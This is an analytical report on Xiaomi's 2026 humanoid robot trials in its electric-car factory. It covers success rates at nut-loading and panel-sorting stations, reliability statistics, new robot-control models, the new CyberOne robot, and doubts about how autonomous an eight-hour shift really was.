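The success rate is also uncertain because the sample is only 142 attempts. The 95% uncertainty range (a Wilson interval) runs from roughly 84% to 94%, so the robots' long-run average could be anything from one failure every eight minutes to one every 21 minutes. This range assumes that attempts are independent and that Xiaomi did not pick its best three hours. If failures cluster, for instance because a camera has shifted slightly, the uncertainty is greater.

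Three hours was too short to demonstrate very high reliability. Even 142 successes in a row would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate was above about 98%. To establish 99.9% with the same confidence, the robots would have to make about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would take 63 hours.

The trial may not have included a battery change either. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while factory shifts last eight to 12, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. McKinsey suggests battery packs that workers can swap in minutes, or fast charging during planned breaks. If a swap took five minutes and no other robot took over, the station would fall about four cars behind with each swap.

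### From success rates to time between failures

A success rate in the high nineties sounds close to perfect. The same rates look rather different as failures per shift.

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Chance of a shift without failures | Average time per good job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 13 minutes | 37 | practically none | 84.3 seconds |
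| 98% | 63 minutes | 7.6 | 0.05% | 77.6 seconds |
| 99% | about 2 hours | 3.8 | 2% | 76.8 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 21 hours | 0.4 | 68% | 76.1 seconds |

The middle rows matter because Xiaomi reported a 98% success rate at the nut station in July 2026, one percentage point below its workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). That would put the workers at about 99%. The July update didn't include a cycle time, as Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out, so the 63 minutes are correct only if the robots still worked at the same pace.

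A robot with a 98% success rate fails twice as often as a worker with a 99% rate. Being confident that the two rates really differ would take roughly 2,300 attempts by each, or about six eight-hour shifts. *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* notes that it is unclear how many cycles the 98% is based on, or whether Xiaomi accounted for rework and human help.

Small error rates also compound when a car passes through many stations. If 100 stations each succeed 99% of the time and nobody corrects any errors, only about 37% of cars come through without an error (0.99 to the power of 100). The figure is 13% at 98% per station and 90% at 99.9%. Because the stations all work at the same time, a 99% success rate would mean an average of one failure per 76-second cycle across the 100 stations.

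This matters for Lei's forecast that humanoids will work in Xiaomi's factories on a large scale, because a plant that can tolerate one station at 98% may not be able to tolerate fifty. It is not an objection to using two robots at a single station.

### What a failure costs

All these calculations treat one failure like another. In a factory, the cost depends on what happens next.

If a nut catches on the pin and the robot frees it and seats it within the 76 seconds, the line isn't delayed, and Xiaomi presumably counted the attempt as a success. Retries can raise the success rate. A robot that gets 70% of jobs right at the first try and fixes two thirds of the rest by retrying reaches 90%. But if a retry takes 20 seconds, the robot has time for one only when the job itself takes no more than 56 seconds. In November Xiaomi credited a robot at a different station with "autonomous error correction",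 according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026).

When the robot cannot recover, a person has to step in. At 30 seconds each, fixing 37 failures takes less than 20 minutes a shift, but somebody has to be nearby for all eight hours. The cost depends mainly on how many stations one attendant can cover. If each call takes two minutes, including the walk, and the attendant should be busy no more than half the time, one person could look after three stations at a 90.2% success rate, about 16 at 98% and about 32 at 99%. Raising the success rate from 90.2% to 98% would therefore cut the number of attendants needed by about four-fifths.

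It is also more awkward for a worker to step in when the robot has two legs. Mike Wilson, chief automation officer at Britain's Manufacturing Technology Centre, says in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Revealing Humanoid Robots* that an emergency stop cuts the power, which halts a conventional robot but makes a humanoid fall over. He adds that the humanoids now in factories are about as big and heavy as a person. A worker therefore needs another way to make the robot safe before reaching in to free a jammed nut.

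Two minutes is longer than the takt time, so each call would delay the station. If every failure stopped the line for two minutes, a success rate of 90.2% would raise the average time per car from 76 to 88 seconds and reduce the output of an eight-hour shift from 379 cars to 328. At 98% the loss would be about 12 cars, and at 99.9% less than one.

A stock of finished floor parts could prevent this. The nut station is in the die-casting workshop, well before final assembly, so the factory could keep the stock between the two. At a 90.2% success rate, the station would fall behind by four to five good parts an hour if nobody repaired the failures. A stock of 20 parts would last a little over four hours, and then the line would have to wait.

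An unnoticed error can be worse than any of these. Automatic tightening machines commonly measure the twisting force and how far they turn, which usually lets them detect a missing or crooked nut. The English accounts of Xiaomi's post do not mention such a check. Without one, a bad nut might go unnoticed until a worker tried to attach another part to it, when the floor was already inside a finished body.

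A robot with a lower success rate can therefore be the better one. Over 10,000 jobs, a robot that succeeds 98% of the time and raises an alarm at every failure causes 200 interruptions and no hidden defects. A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time but detects only half of its failures causes 25 interruptions and 25 hidden defects. Most plants would presumably prefer the second robot for a nut that holds carpet, but they would want the first for a nut that holds a seat.

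### How reliable does a station have to be?

The nut station probably needs a reliability nearer 99% than 99.9%, unless Xiaomi measured the workers differently, for example by counting only the mistakes they left uncorrected. By Xiaomi's own figure, workers there get the job wrong about four times a shift, and the factory evidently copes. RoboHorizon wrote that a production-ready system needs a reliability above 99.9%, but gave no source. eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* also argues for a stricter standard, saying that a production line cannot tolerate a robot that occasionally gets the job wrong.

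Some robot developers also treat 99% as the threshold. Generalist, which develops AI for robots, calls its new model's success rates "production-level", and Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) puts them at 99%. Generalist has an interest in this threshold because its model has just reached it.

Figure AI's targets at BMW are more useful because they apply to a particular job in a car plant. Figure wanted the robot to complete more than 99% of cycles correctly and to need no interventions in a shift. The second target is much harder to meet, because when the robot made one of the few errors that the first allows, it would have to recover without anyone pausing or resetting it.

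How often a robot fails also depends on its pace. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, reported a success rate above 99.9% for its G2 robot on a production line, in a company release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. Each operation took 19 to 20 seconds, so a robot that just reached 99.9% would fail about once every five and a half hours. At Xiaomi's slower pace, a robot with the same success rate would fail about once every 21 hours. AgiBot also reported more than 140 hours of continuous operation in total, with less than 4% lost to downtime.

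Engineers often combine such measures into one figure, overall equipment effectiveness, by multiplying the share of planned time the equipment runs, its speed as a share of the intended speed, and the share of its output that is good. Xiaomi's robots would score 90.2% if they ran at the intended speed with no downtime, or about 87% if they lost 4% of the time. AgiBot's figures give about 96%, assuming its robot ran at the intended speed.

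Carmakers also want evidence that a result will last. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, Toyota evaluated humanoids for a year before putting them to work at its Canadian operation. Andreas Kühne, who manages AI projects in production at Audi, insists on a commitment from all the company's plants, such as every paint shop, before a project goes ahead. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility, said in Instrumental's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?* that factories want predictability and consistent output. Consistency matters even when the average success rate is the same, because an attendant can handle one failure an hour far more easily than eight in ten minutes.

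The hardware also has to last. Xiaomi's robot hand passed a test of 150,000 grips, according to GMT8 Press' *Lei Jun reveals new progress of Xiaomi's robot team* (2026). That would be enough for about 396 eight-hour shifts at the nut station with one grip per job, or 132 with three, since the robot often has to adjust its hold. This is respectable for a hand with many small moving parts, although a grip in a test may be gentler than one on a steel nut.

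Lei Jun called production takt a "huge, hard-to-cross chasm" between the laboratory and the factory, in Zhang and Xing's translation. His demand for 10,000 successes in a row is the strictest standard. A robot that succeeded 99.9% of the time would have about one chance in 22,000 of meeting it. Workers who succeeded 99% of the time would have practically none, so Lei's standard can't be a requirement for whoever loads the nuts.

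It makes more sense as a requirement for the whole process, including the checks that follow. If a worker or robot gets 1% of jobs wrong and an inspection catches 99% of those errors, one job in 10,000 will have an error that the inspection missed.

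## From 90.2% to 98%, April to July 2026

On 14 July 2026, four months after the trial, Xiaomi reported that its humanoids now loaded the nuts on both sides correctly in 98% of attempts, up from 90.2%. By the company's count, its human workers did one percentage point better. The robots had also started two new jobs in final assembly, sorting plastic panels and folding empty parts boxes, and succeeded 90% of the time at each. That month Xiaomi also published Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a new model for controlling robots.

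### Were the conditions the same as in March?

The announcement, as reported by IT之家, again gives the two-sided success rate, the same measure as before. If the two sides fail independently, each side's success rate rose from about 95% to about 99%.

The other conditions may have changed. Besides the cycle time, the July report left out the robots' uptime and level of autonomy, as Humanoid Guide noted. Christa added that it was unclear what counted as an error.

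The missing cycle time matters most, because a robot with more time can try again. If the robots in March had been able to retry every failed job, and four in five retries had worked, their success rate would have been 98% (90.2 + 0.8 × 9.8) without any improvement in skill. The pace was probably similar, since Xiaomi had no obvious reason to give up the one it had advertised in March and the station still had to supply a production line. However, the company did not confirm this.

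If Xiaomi again counted about 142 attempts, failures fell from 14 to three, a drop too large to put down to luck. But if it measured many runs and published a good one, the usual success rate could be lower than 98%. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would reach 98% in about one in 14 three-hour runs.

### The human baseline

The comparison with workers also comes from Xiaomi. Its announcement gives only the gap of one percentage point, and the 99% that some news reports give for people is that gap added to the robots' 98%. Xiaomi did not publish how many workers or jobs the comparison covers.

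The announcement also gives a "success rate" (成功率) for the robots but a "pass rate" (合格率) for the workers, which in manufacturing usually means the share of finished work that passes inspection. Under that definition, a nut that a worker drops, picks up and seats properly counts as a pass. Xiaomi may have applied the same rule to the robots, but it did not say how it counted such cases for either group.

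It is also unclear whether the workers' rate is for one side or both. If it is for one side, the robots have already caught up, since 98% for both sides means about 99% for each. Otherwise, the robots still fail twice as often as people do.

A 1% failure rate is surprisingly high for a person putting nuts on pins. Some of these failures may come from faulty nuts or castings, which would make a robot fail too. In that case, 99% could be close to the best anyone can do at this station, and the robots themselves would cause only about half of their remaining failures.

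According to 凤凰网's *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习”* (2026), Xiaomi joked that the robot "interns" were 1% short of a permanent job. The joke makes the workers' rate the standard for success, so it would be useful to know how Xiaomi measured that rate.

### What raised the success rate

Xiaomi has published little explanation for the gain. TechNode and 辛 both attribute it to four months of iteration, and neither identifies a technical change at the nut station.

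钟钧渤's *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」，柔性工件长时作业成功率逼近人工水平* (2026), an article on the technology site IT168, credited the improvement to better perception, control and decision-making, and to data collected on the line, but cited no source. Christa took Xiaomi's new AI models as a sign of how strongly the company relies on data from its own production. The paper *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* doesn't support that reading. Most of the model's training data come from people using hand-held grippers, and Xiaomi recorded its own robot data in homes. Some of the hand-held recordings come from industrial sites, but the paper doesn't mention the car factory.

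Reinforcement learning is the most plausible cause of the improvement, because Xiaomi was already using it at the station in March and it improves with practice. At the March success rate, 20 eight-hour shifts would have given the system more than 700 failures to learn from. A robot can also learn to avoid the causes of failure that Xiaomi listed in March, such as a bad grip or the pull of the magnet.

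A new hand is a less likely explanation for the improvement, because the July announcement describes a hand upgrade as still to come, at least for one step of the box-folding job. The engineers could also have changed the station. A weaker magnet or a more tapered pin would raise the success rate even with the same robots and software. The robots also had more than these four months of experience, since Xiaomi began testing them on the production line in 2025, according to 钟钧渤's *雷军晒小米机器人工厂"实习"视频* (2026).

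### Sorting panels for the centre console

Both new jobs are in the logistics area of the final assembly workshop, where people prepare parts for the line. In one, the robot sorts the panels that cover the sides of the centre console, between the front seats. It takes them out of a box and puts them into a rack in the right order.

Xiaomi's July announcement, 辛's description of the company's video and a November article, 量子位's *人形机器人开始拼真活，光跑跳翻跟头的路子走不远了* (2026), give these steps:

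1. A self-driving cart brings a box of panels. The factory's computer system tells the robot which panel to take and which slot in the rack to put it in.
2. The robot reaches into the box, which has three rows of panels. To get to the far row, it leans forward and steadies itself with one hand on the edge of the box.
3. It picks up the panel and uses both hands to adjust its grip.
4. It turns to the rack on the other side and pushes the panel into a narrow slot.
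5. If the panel catches, the robot changes the angle slightly and tries again.

The link to the factory's system makes the job easier, because without it a worker would have to read the order from a paper list. It also removes one source of mistakes, although the robot can still pick up the wrong panel.

Workers on the line take panels from a rack that the robot has already filled, so one slow attempt doesn't delay a car, as it might at the nut station. The robot still has to keep up on average. If each car needs a left and a right panel, a line that builds a car every 76 seconds uses one panel every 38 seconds. Xiaomi did not publish a cycle time for this job in July.

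It also left open what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is one panel, a rack with 20 slots would contain at least one mistake about seven times in eight, and someone would have to check almost every rack. Checking would take less time than sorting the panels, but it would still use some of the labour the robot is supposed to save.

Lei Jun shared an uncut video of the work, which 辛 says is 15 minutes long. At one panel every 38 seconds, it would show about 24 panels. Xiaomi did not attempt a full eight-hour shift at the station until later in the year, according to IT之家.

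Reports also differ on what was a "first". IT之家 carried an announcement that this was the first time Xiaomi's own robots had worked on flexible car parts for a long period. TechNode reported that it was the first time any humanoid had done so in a car factory. The narrower claim is safer, since Xiaomi is unlikely to know what every other company has tried.

### Why flexible workpieces are hard

Lei said the hardest thing for a factory robot is to work steadily for a long time with large, irregular, flexible parts. The console panels fit this description because they are long strips of soft plastic that bend and slip in the hand.

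How a rigid part such as a nut sits in a robot's fingers determines where every edge of the part is. The far end of a flexible panel, however, can move while the grip stays the same, so a method like TacRefineNet, which corrects the hand's position on a part, can produce a perfect grip on a panel whose far end is pointing at the wrong slot.

How far the end droops depends heavily on where the robot holds the panel. The textbook formula for a uniform strip held firmly at one end, if it bends only a little, is

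δ = wL⁴ / (8EI)

Here δ is the droop at the free end, w is the weight per unit length, L is the length sticking out from the hand, E is the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. Because L is raised to the fourth power, a strip that sticks out twice as far droops 16 times as much. A real panel has a more complicated shape, but the formula shows why it is worth taking a few seconds to get a better grip before going to the rack.

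Pushing the panel into the slot is also difficult because a long, soft part may buckle when it hits the edge, so the hand keeps moving forward while the tip stays where it is. A stiff part pushes straight back on the hand, and the robot can detect the problem at once. The force that a slender strip can take before it buckles falls with the square of its free length, so doubling the length cuts the force to a quarter.

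Xiaomi's remedy is what it calls active compliance. The robot measures the forces at the end of its arm and gives way to them, rather than moving to a fixed position whatever is in the way. In a simple version of the method, the software makes the hand behave as if a spring were pulling it towards its target:

F = k(x_target − x)

F is the force the hand applies, x is its actual position, and k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. Suppose the panel catches 5 millimetres short of the target. At a stiff setting of 10 newtons per millimetre, the robot would push with 50 newtons, enough to bend a soft panel badly. At 1 newton per millimetre, it would push with only 5 newtons and could move the panel around gently until it slipped in. The softer setting is less precise, because the hand also drifts when something brushes against it. Xiaomi did not publish the settings it uses.

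### Folding and returning boxes

The other new job is handling the boxes that parts arrive in. Their sides fold down, presumably so that the empty boxes take up less room on the way back. Xiaomi was already testing two jobs in March, box handling and badge fitting. The July announcement, as TechNode and 辛 reported it, contains no result for badge fitting.

The work goes roughly as follows:

1. One robot sets an empty box down in front of another.
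2. The second robot hooks a finger into a pull ring, releases the catch and folds one side down.
3. It turns the box until the catch on the other side faces it, and folds that side too.
4. When several folded boxes have piled up, the robots push the stack to the collection point.

The pull ring is the delicate part because the robot has to feel whether its fingertip is behind the ring, then pull in the right direction while the other arm holds the box. Turning the box in step 3 is a workaround that takes extra time. Xiaomi plans to try folding the second side without turning the box once the robot has better hands.

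The robots have to match each other's pace, because a box that arrives early gets in the way and one that arrives late leaves the second robot idle. They exchange status through the factory's system. Xiaomi reported that it had solved this coordination, but did not make clear whether the 90% covers one robot's part of the job or the whole sequence. If each robot gets its own part right 90% of the time, the two together might get only about 81% of boxes right.

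Staff can also take over a robot remotely if it is about to do something dangerous or irreversible. This is sensible in a factory, but it makes the success rate harder to interpret. A takeover should count as a failure, but Xiaomi did not report how often staff took over or how it counted those cases.

Xin concluded from the new jobs that the robots' skills carry over from one station to another. The evidence for this is weak. The robots can evidently do three different jobs, which a welding robot could not do without new tools and fixtures. But Xiaomi may have trained the software for each station almost from scratch. To show that skills carry over, Xiaomi would have to publish how much training the second and third jobs took compared with the first.

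### Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and its 100,000 hours

The new model is meant to reduce that training. Xiaomi made many of the recordings for the previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, by teleoperation, which is slow and expensive. Each hour of teleoperation occupies a robot, and the recordings tend to cover a narrow range of tasks and places.

For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, people recorded most of the movements without a robot. They used a Universal Manipulation Interface, a gripper that a person operates by hand while cameras record what it does. They made more than 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites, and outdoors. 雷峰网's *给机器人造一座「数据工厂」，小米 Robotics-U0 如何破解具身智能最难的一道题？* describes a similar method in India, where factory workers wear cameras on their heads while they assemble, sort and carry parts.

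A recording is much more useful for training when it comes with a written description. Normally people divide each recording into meaningful steps and write an instruction for each one, which is impractical for 100,000 hours of recordings. Xiaomi's researchers instead cut the recordings automatically into segments of equal length. Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model that can interpret images, then described how the gripper and the objects moved in each segment. This took about two weeks, roughly 1/300 of the time it would take to play the recordings.

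One of these descriptions might read "the gripper closes on the cup and the cup moves from the table to the tray", whereas a person would tell a robot to "clear the table". The model therefore first learned to produce the movements that lead from one described situation to the next. A second stage of training, on about 10,000 hours of recordings, taught it to follow ordinary instructions and to control robots instead of hand-held grippers. More than 7,200 of those hours came from Xiaomi's own robots, over 1,000 from hand-held recordings with instructions, and the rest from public collections.

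The design is close to that of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and the researchers again had to deal with copying. During training, the vision-language model also proposes movements, and performance fell if the smaller movement network had access to these proposals. The researchers suspect that the network copied the proposals instead of using the images, so they blocked its access to them.

### More data or a larger model?

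The researchers tested how much the model improved with more data and with greater size. To save computing power, they used about 20,000 hours of the hand-held recordings, a fifth of the total.

They first measured how closely the model's predicted movements matched recordings it had not seen. The errors fell with more data or a larger model, but the amount of data made more difference than model size. When trained on an eighth or a quarter of the 20,000 hours, the model began to memorise its training examples and got worse at new ones. The researchers concluded that the amount of data was the main bottleneck.

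They then gave each version the second stage of training and tested it on real robots in rooms that were not in its training data. The tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, tidying a table and tidying a sofa.

| Hours of hand-held recordings | Model size (parameters) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.1 billion | 26% |
| about 2,500 | 5.1 billion | 53% |
| about 10,000 | 5.1 billion | 69% |
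| about 20,000 | 2.6 billion | 61% |
| about 20,000 | 5.1 billion | 75% |
| about 20,000 | 10.5 billion | 79% |

These results support the use of hand-held recordings, since even 2,500 hours doubled the success rate. They show less clearly whether data matter more than model size. Eight times as much data added 22 percentage points and a model four times as large added 18, so size helped slightly more per doubling on average. But the last doubling of the data added six points, compared with four for the last doubling of the model. The conclusion that data matter more is therefore based mainly on the prediction errors. The experiments also stop at 20,000 hours, so they can't show how much the other 80,000 contributed.

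### Learning a new task from a few hours of data

The test most relevant to a factory measured how quickly the model could learn a new task. The researchers chose four tasks that were not in Xiaomi's own robot data: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer with paper and packing a box. They trained the model further on 36 hours of recordings, an average of nine hours per task, and trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in the same way.

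Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts (75%) and π0.5 in 16 of 40 (40%), with ten attempts per task for each model. A gap this wide cannot plausibly be due to chance, but the results for single tasks are much less certain. The printer task is the most similar to Xiaomi's panel job, because paper also bends. On that task, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and the better of the other two models, π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, succeeded in two.

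Xiaomi ran the comparison itself, and the second stage of its model's training had probably included the same kinds of robot. The test is therefore stronger evidence that Xiaomi's method works on Xiaomi's robots than that the model is better in general.

If the result carried over to a factory, engineers could start a new station with a day or two of recordings. Nine hours is enough for about 426 demonstrations of a 76-second job. For its earlier model, Xiaomi recorded hundreds of hours each of Lego work and towel folding. With so little recording needed, it would make sense to use a humanoid robot for small jobs that change every few months, where a conventional robot rarely pays for itself.

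But a robot that succeeds 75% of the time, making one attempt every 76 seconds, would still fail about every five minutes. More recordings would help, as they did for all the models in the test, but the last few percentage points would probably require practice at the station itself, as with the nuts. The new model also has no touch input and learned mostly from simple grippers, whereas the factory robots have five-fingered hands with sensitive fingertips.

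Precise work remains a weakness even in simulation. On the RoboDojo benchmark, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the best results of the ten models compared but completed only 19% of the precision tasks. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, against 46.6% for the previous best.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* does not mention the nut station or the 98%. Xiaomi could have used an early version of the model there, but the only factory software it has described in detail is the system from March, which it built on Xiaomi-Robotics-0. In November the company named the new model as the basis for a trial in staff apartments, IT之家 reported, but did not link the model to the factory.

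### The U0 model

In July, Xiaomi also released Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, a much larger model with 38 billion parameters. Christa describes it as a model that helps robots perceive their surroundings and plan their actions. 雷峰网 presents it as a "data factory", a cheap way to produce training material for robots on a large scale. The descriptions are compatible, since a model that can predict what will happen in a scene can both help a robot plan and generate artificial training examples for another model.

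According to Christa, U0 scored 73.64 on the WorldArena benchmark, ranking first of 126 models. Its most obvious use in the factory would be to generate examples of rare failures, such as a nut jamming at an odd angle, which a robot with a 98% success rate seldom encounters. Neither Christa nor 雷峰网 reports that Xiaomi has tried this.

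## A new robot and an eight-hour shift, August to November 2026

Five weeks after the July results, Xiaomi showed a new CyberOne at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, which opened on 19 August 2026. In early November the company announced that two of its humanoids had worked an eight-hour shift at the panel-sorting station, where their success rate in July had been 90%. The shift was the longest run Xiaomi had reported, but the company published fewer figures about it than about the three-hour run in March.

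### The new CyberOne

The robot is about 1.70 metres tall, weighs 66 kilograms and has 66 degrees of freedom, half of them in its hands, according to 于's *小米新一代人形机器人亮相世界机器人大会，身高1.7米全身66个自由度* (2026). It is 7 centimetres shorter and 14 kilograms heavier than the 2022 CyberOne, and has about three times as many degrees of freedom. Both robots are also called 铁大 (Tieda) in Chinese, according to 快科技's *小米机器人CyberOne海外首秀引围观* (2026).

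A door hinge has one degree of freedom, and a human shoulder has three. An arm needs six to put a hand anywhere within reach and at any angle. A seventh lets the elbow move aside while the hand stays still, which helps when a robot reaches into a deep box. Xiaomi has not confirmed how the 33 degrees of freedom outside the new robot's hands are divided, but a plausible division is seven in each arm, six in each leg, and seven across the waist and neck.

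The total of 33 degrees of freedom doesn't divide evenly between two identical hands, so each probably has 16 or 17, about as many as a Figure 02 hand. The total also doesn't show how many joints have their own motor. In the hand from Xiaomi's touch research, motors drove only six of the 11 joints.

### What the factory contributed to the design

Xiaomi's engineers started from the movements of workers in more than 2,000 jobs at the car factory, according to ITBear's *小米新一代人形机器人亮相世界机器人大会，1.7米身高66个关节，工厂“实习”成果显著* (2026). They then used the space a person can reach to work out which joints a robot would need.

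In October the company presented another hand, with 21 degrees of freedom. To train it, Xiaomi collected data on 1,827 of the 2,579 standard operating procedures (written instructions for a job) in 16 sections of final assembly, 量子位 reported. The hand is probably a later design than the August robot's, because a pair would have 42 degrees of freedom, more than that robot's two hands combined.

Other companies at the conference were simplifying their robots to cut costs and get them into use sooner, according to 每日经济新闻's *实探“2026世界机器人大会”* (2026). Some had replaced five-fingered hands with two-fingered grippers, and many had chosen wheels. A gripper can pick up a nut, but it would struggle to hook a pull ring on a folding box. Lei Jun argued for the more complicated machine on Weibo in November, saying it can move to other jobs without hardware changes.

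The drawback of this flexibility is that more joints can fail. If each joint had a 99.9% chance of getting through a week without a fault, a robot with 21 joints would have about a 98% chance of doing so, and one with 66 joints about 94%. Figure's robot at BMW illustrates the risk, as its crowded forearm broke more often than any other part.

### What visitors saw

In Beijing the robot played a florist. It picked up scented sheets, scattered flowers, handed items to visitors, shook hands, bumped fists and made heart signs. According to 钟钧渤, Xiaomi said that a large AI model interpreted speech and the surroundings and chose the movements without a fixed script. Two weeks later the robot first appeared abroad, at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin, where it greeted people and made a V sign.

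None of this closely resembles the factory work. A visitor reaching for a flower corrects the robot's error of several centimetres without noticing, whereas a nut has to fit onto its pin. The demonstration had no time limit and no published count of failures. It was evidence that the robot could interact with a crowd, and perhaps that it could respond to things its engineers had not planned in detail.

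### Which robot worked in March and July?

Several reports connect the new robot with the earlier factory work. According to 于, Lu Weibing said on an earnings call that the robot had trained in the car factory for four months. According to the headline of 香港商报's *小米新一代人形機器人「鐵大」亮相* (2026), its "internship" there took place early in the year. 快科技 cites the rise from 90.2% to 98% at the nut station as proof that the new robot is more than an exhibit.

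The dates are inconclusive. If Lu was speaking in August, a start four months earlier would fall in April, after the March trial. But Lu may have been repeating the "four months" from the July announcement, which was counted from March. Humanoid Guide pointed out that the July announcement did not name the model.

Prototypes of the new generation probably did the work in both months, at least some of them with older hands, since Xiaomi said in July that better hands were still to come. If the company changed robots between March and July, some of the gain at the nut station could have come from the hardware rather than practice.

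The evidence for November is clearer. 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026) attributes the eight-hour shift to the new-generation robot, and Gasgoo attributes it to Xiaomi's "latest" robot. Long Văn's *Xiaomi khoe robot hình người đã có thể làm việc* (2026) calls the two machines CyberOne 02 and cites two Chinese news outlets.

### The eight-hour shift

Xiaomi announced the shift on 3 November, as the World Internet Conference opened in Wuzhen and gave the company two awards, one for its robot technology. IT之家 reported that, according to Xiaomi, this was the robots' first attempt at an eight-hour job, and they met the station's production need for the full day, corrected errors on their own and coordinated with the factory's systems. Xiaomi called the result a preliminary validation.

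量子位 published a much fuller, admiring account. Two humanoids worked in parallel and stopped only to charge. As in July, they tried again when a panel caught in its slot. When a panel fell, a smaller robot on wheels left its own work to clear it away. When self-driving carts were full, they left and empty ones replaced them, without anyone scanning a code or pressing a button. A safety attendant stood nearby for the whole shift and never stepped in.

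This account mentions suction pads slipping, which is puzzling because the July reports describe robots that held the panels in their hands. If the robots did use suction, the shift is weak evidence of what their fingers can do.

A robot with a low battery went to a charging point by itself while its partner took over. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, repeats a blogger's claim that charging happened twice, after 3 hours 2 minutes and after 6 hours 3 minutes. The source is weak, but three hours is within the usual range for a humanoid's battery. A three-hour battery life would also explain why the March trial lasted three hours.

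While one robot charges, the other has to do the work of both or the station slows down. At two panels per car, the line uses about 758 panels in an eight-hour shift. With two robots working, each would have 76 seconds to place a panel, and one working alone would have 38. A stock of filled racks could cover a short absence. The reports don't give the charging time.

The claim about the full day's need also depends on how many cars the station supplied. Xiaomi delivered more than 50,000 cars in October, or about 1,600 a day. To supply panels for all of them in eight hours, the two robots together would have to place one every nine seconds. Robots that turn, lean and retry are unlikely to work that fast, so the station probably supplied only one line, or the "full day" was a single shift.

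### The missing figures

Xiaomi did not publish the number of panels or the success rate for the shift, as Maxam notes, citing the electric vehicle site Electrek. The table compares what is known about the three results.

| | March, nuts | July, panels | November, panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 hours | 15-minute uncut video | 8 hours |
| Success rate | 90.2% | 90% | not published |
| Number of attempts | not published | not published | not published |
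| Pace | 76 seconds | not published | "full day's need" |
| Human help | not published | not published | none from the attendant, according to 量子位 |

At July's 90% success rate, a shift of 758 panels would include about 76 failures, or one every six minutes, and the attendant could hardly have ignored them all. The robots may have become much more reliable since July, cleared jams that Xiaomi had previously counted as failures, or left some panels in the wrong slots for a worker to find later. All three explanations are consistent with an attendant who did nothing, but only the first two would be good news for Xiaomi.

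Even the number of panels would help in judging the robots' reliability. If they had placed 758 without a failure, their success rate would be above about 99.6% with 95% confidence. With 200 panels and no failures, that lower bound would be about 98.5%.

### How autonomous were the robots?

By mid-November the video had prompted doubts about how much real autonomy it showed, according to Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026). The video can't resolve those doubts, partly because it runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed. At 30 frames a second and 100 times normal speed, consecutive frames are 3.3 seconds apart in real time, so somebody could straighten a panel and step back within a frame or two. Xiaomi's uncut July video is better evidence of how the robots move, but it covers only 15 minutes.

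Someone off camera could also have helped the robot. Xiaomi acknowledged in July that staff can take over a robot remotely. A remote operator could free a stuck panel while the attendant stood still, and it would look exactly as if the robot had corrected its own mistake.

The accounts by IT之家 and Gasgoo don't mention whether remote staff took over at any point during the shift. In Xiaomi's announcement, the claim of autonomous error correction comes closest to addressing this.

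People are unlikely to have steered both robots for eight hours. Xiaomi has published models that can handle objects on their own, and the behaviour in the video extends what it described in July. Occasional remote help is much harder to rule out. Such help would not make the shift fake, but it would mean the robots need somebody on call all day.

An intervention log would be enough to answer most of these questions. It would record the time, cause and duration of every stop or correction, and whether the robot, the wheeled helper, the attendant or a remote operator solved the problem. It would have to include remote commands, since no camera on the factory floor can detect them.

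Xiaomi probably has most of this information already. The factory's computer system assigns each panel to a slot, so it should be able to count the panels. The company's engineers also evidently know how to record human takeovers, because they used such recordings as training data in a separate trial in staff apartments, according to 量子位.

A log from Xiaomi would still not be independent evidence. In March, eWEEK suggested further tests, including of how the robots cope with misaligned parts, different lighting, clutter and wear. An outside observer could choose the day, move a box by a few centimetres, and check the finished racks against the factory's orders. An uncut video at normal speed, with a clock in view, would be an easy start.

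### Robots as a business

eWeek reported in August, citing the Chinese technology site 36Kr, that Xiaomi's robotics business has no revenue from outside the company and is still working on prototypes and internal tests. Lu has said that humanoids remain some distance from mass commercialisation, and the robot Xiaomi exhibited in August was a prototype.

Xiang Diyun, who now runs the robotics division, was unusually frank about its history at the Beijing conference. People inside Xiaomi had asked what the robots were for ever since the project began in 2021, Xiang told 每日经济新闻. The company kept increasing its investment but stopped presenting new robot technology after 2023. Xiang said the March trial persuaded Lei that the robots might have a real industrial use. Xiang also said the trial lasted four hours, rather than the three reported in Xiaomi's technical post. Xiang may have misspoken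 or meant a different run.

Research spending is large, but little of the published detail concerns robots. Gasgoo gives the following figures for the whole company:

- 105.5 billion yuan on research and development from 2021 to 2025, including 33.1 billion in 2025.
- More than 200 billion yuan planned over the next five years.
- More than 60 billion yuan for AI over the next three.

The five-year plan averages 40 billion yuan a year, about a fifth more than Xiaomi spent in 2025. The AI budget averages 20 billion a year, but it also covers language models and other work. The robots' share could be anything from a small fraction to several billion yuan, so these totals are poor evidence of how seriously Xiaomi takes the robots.

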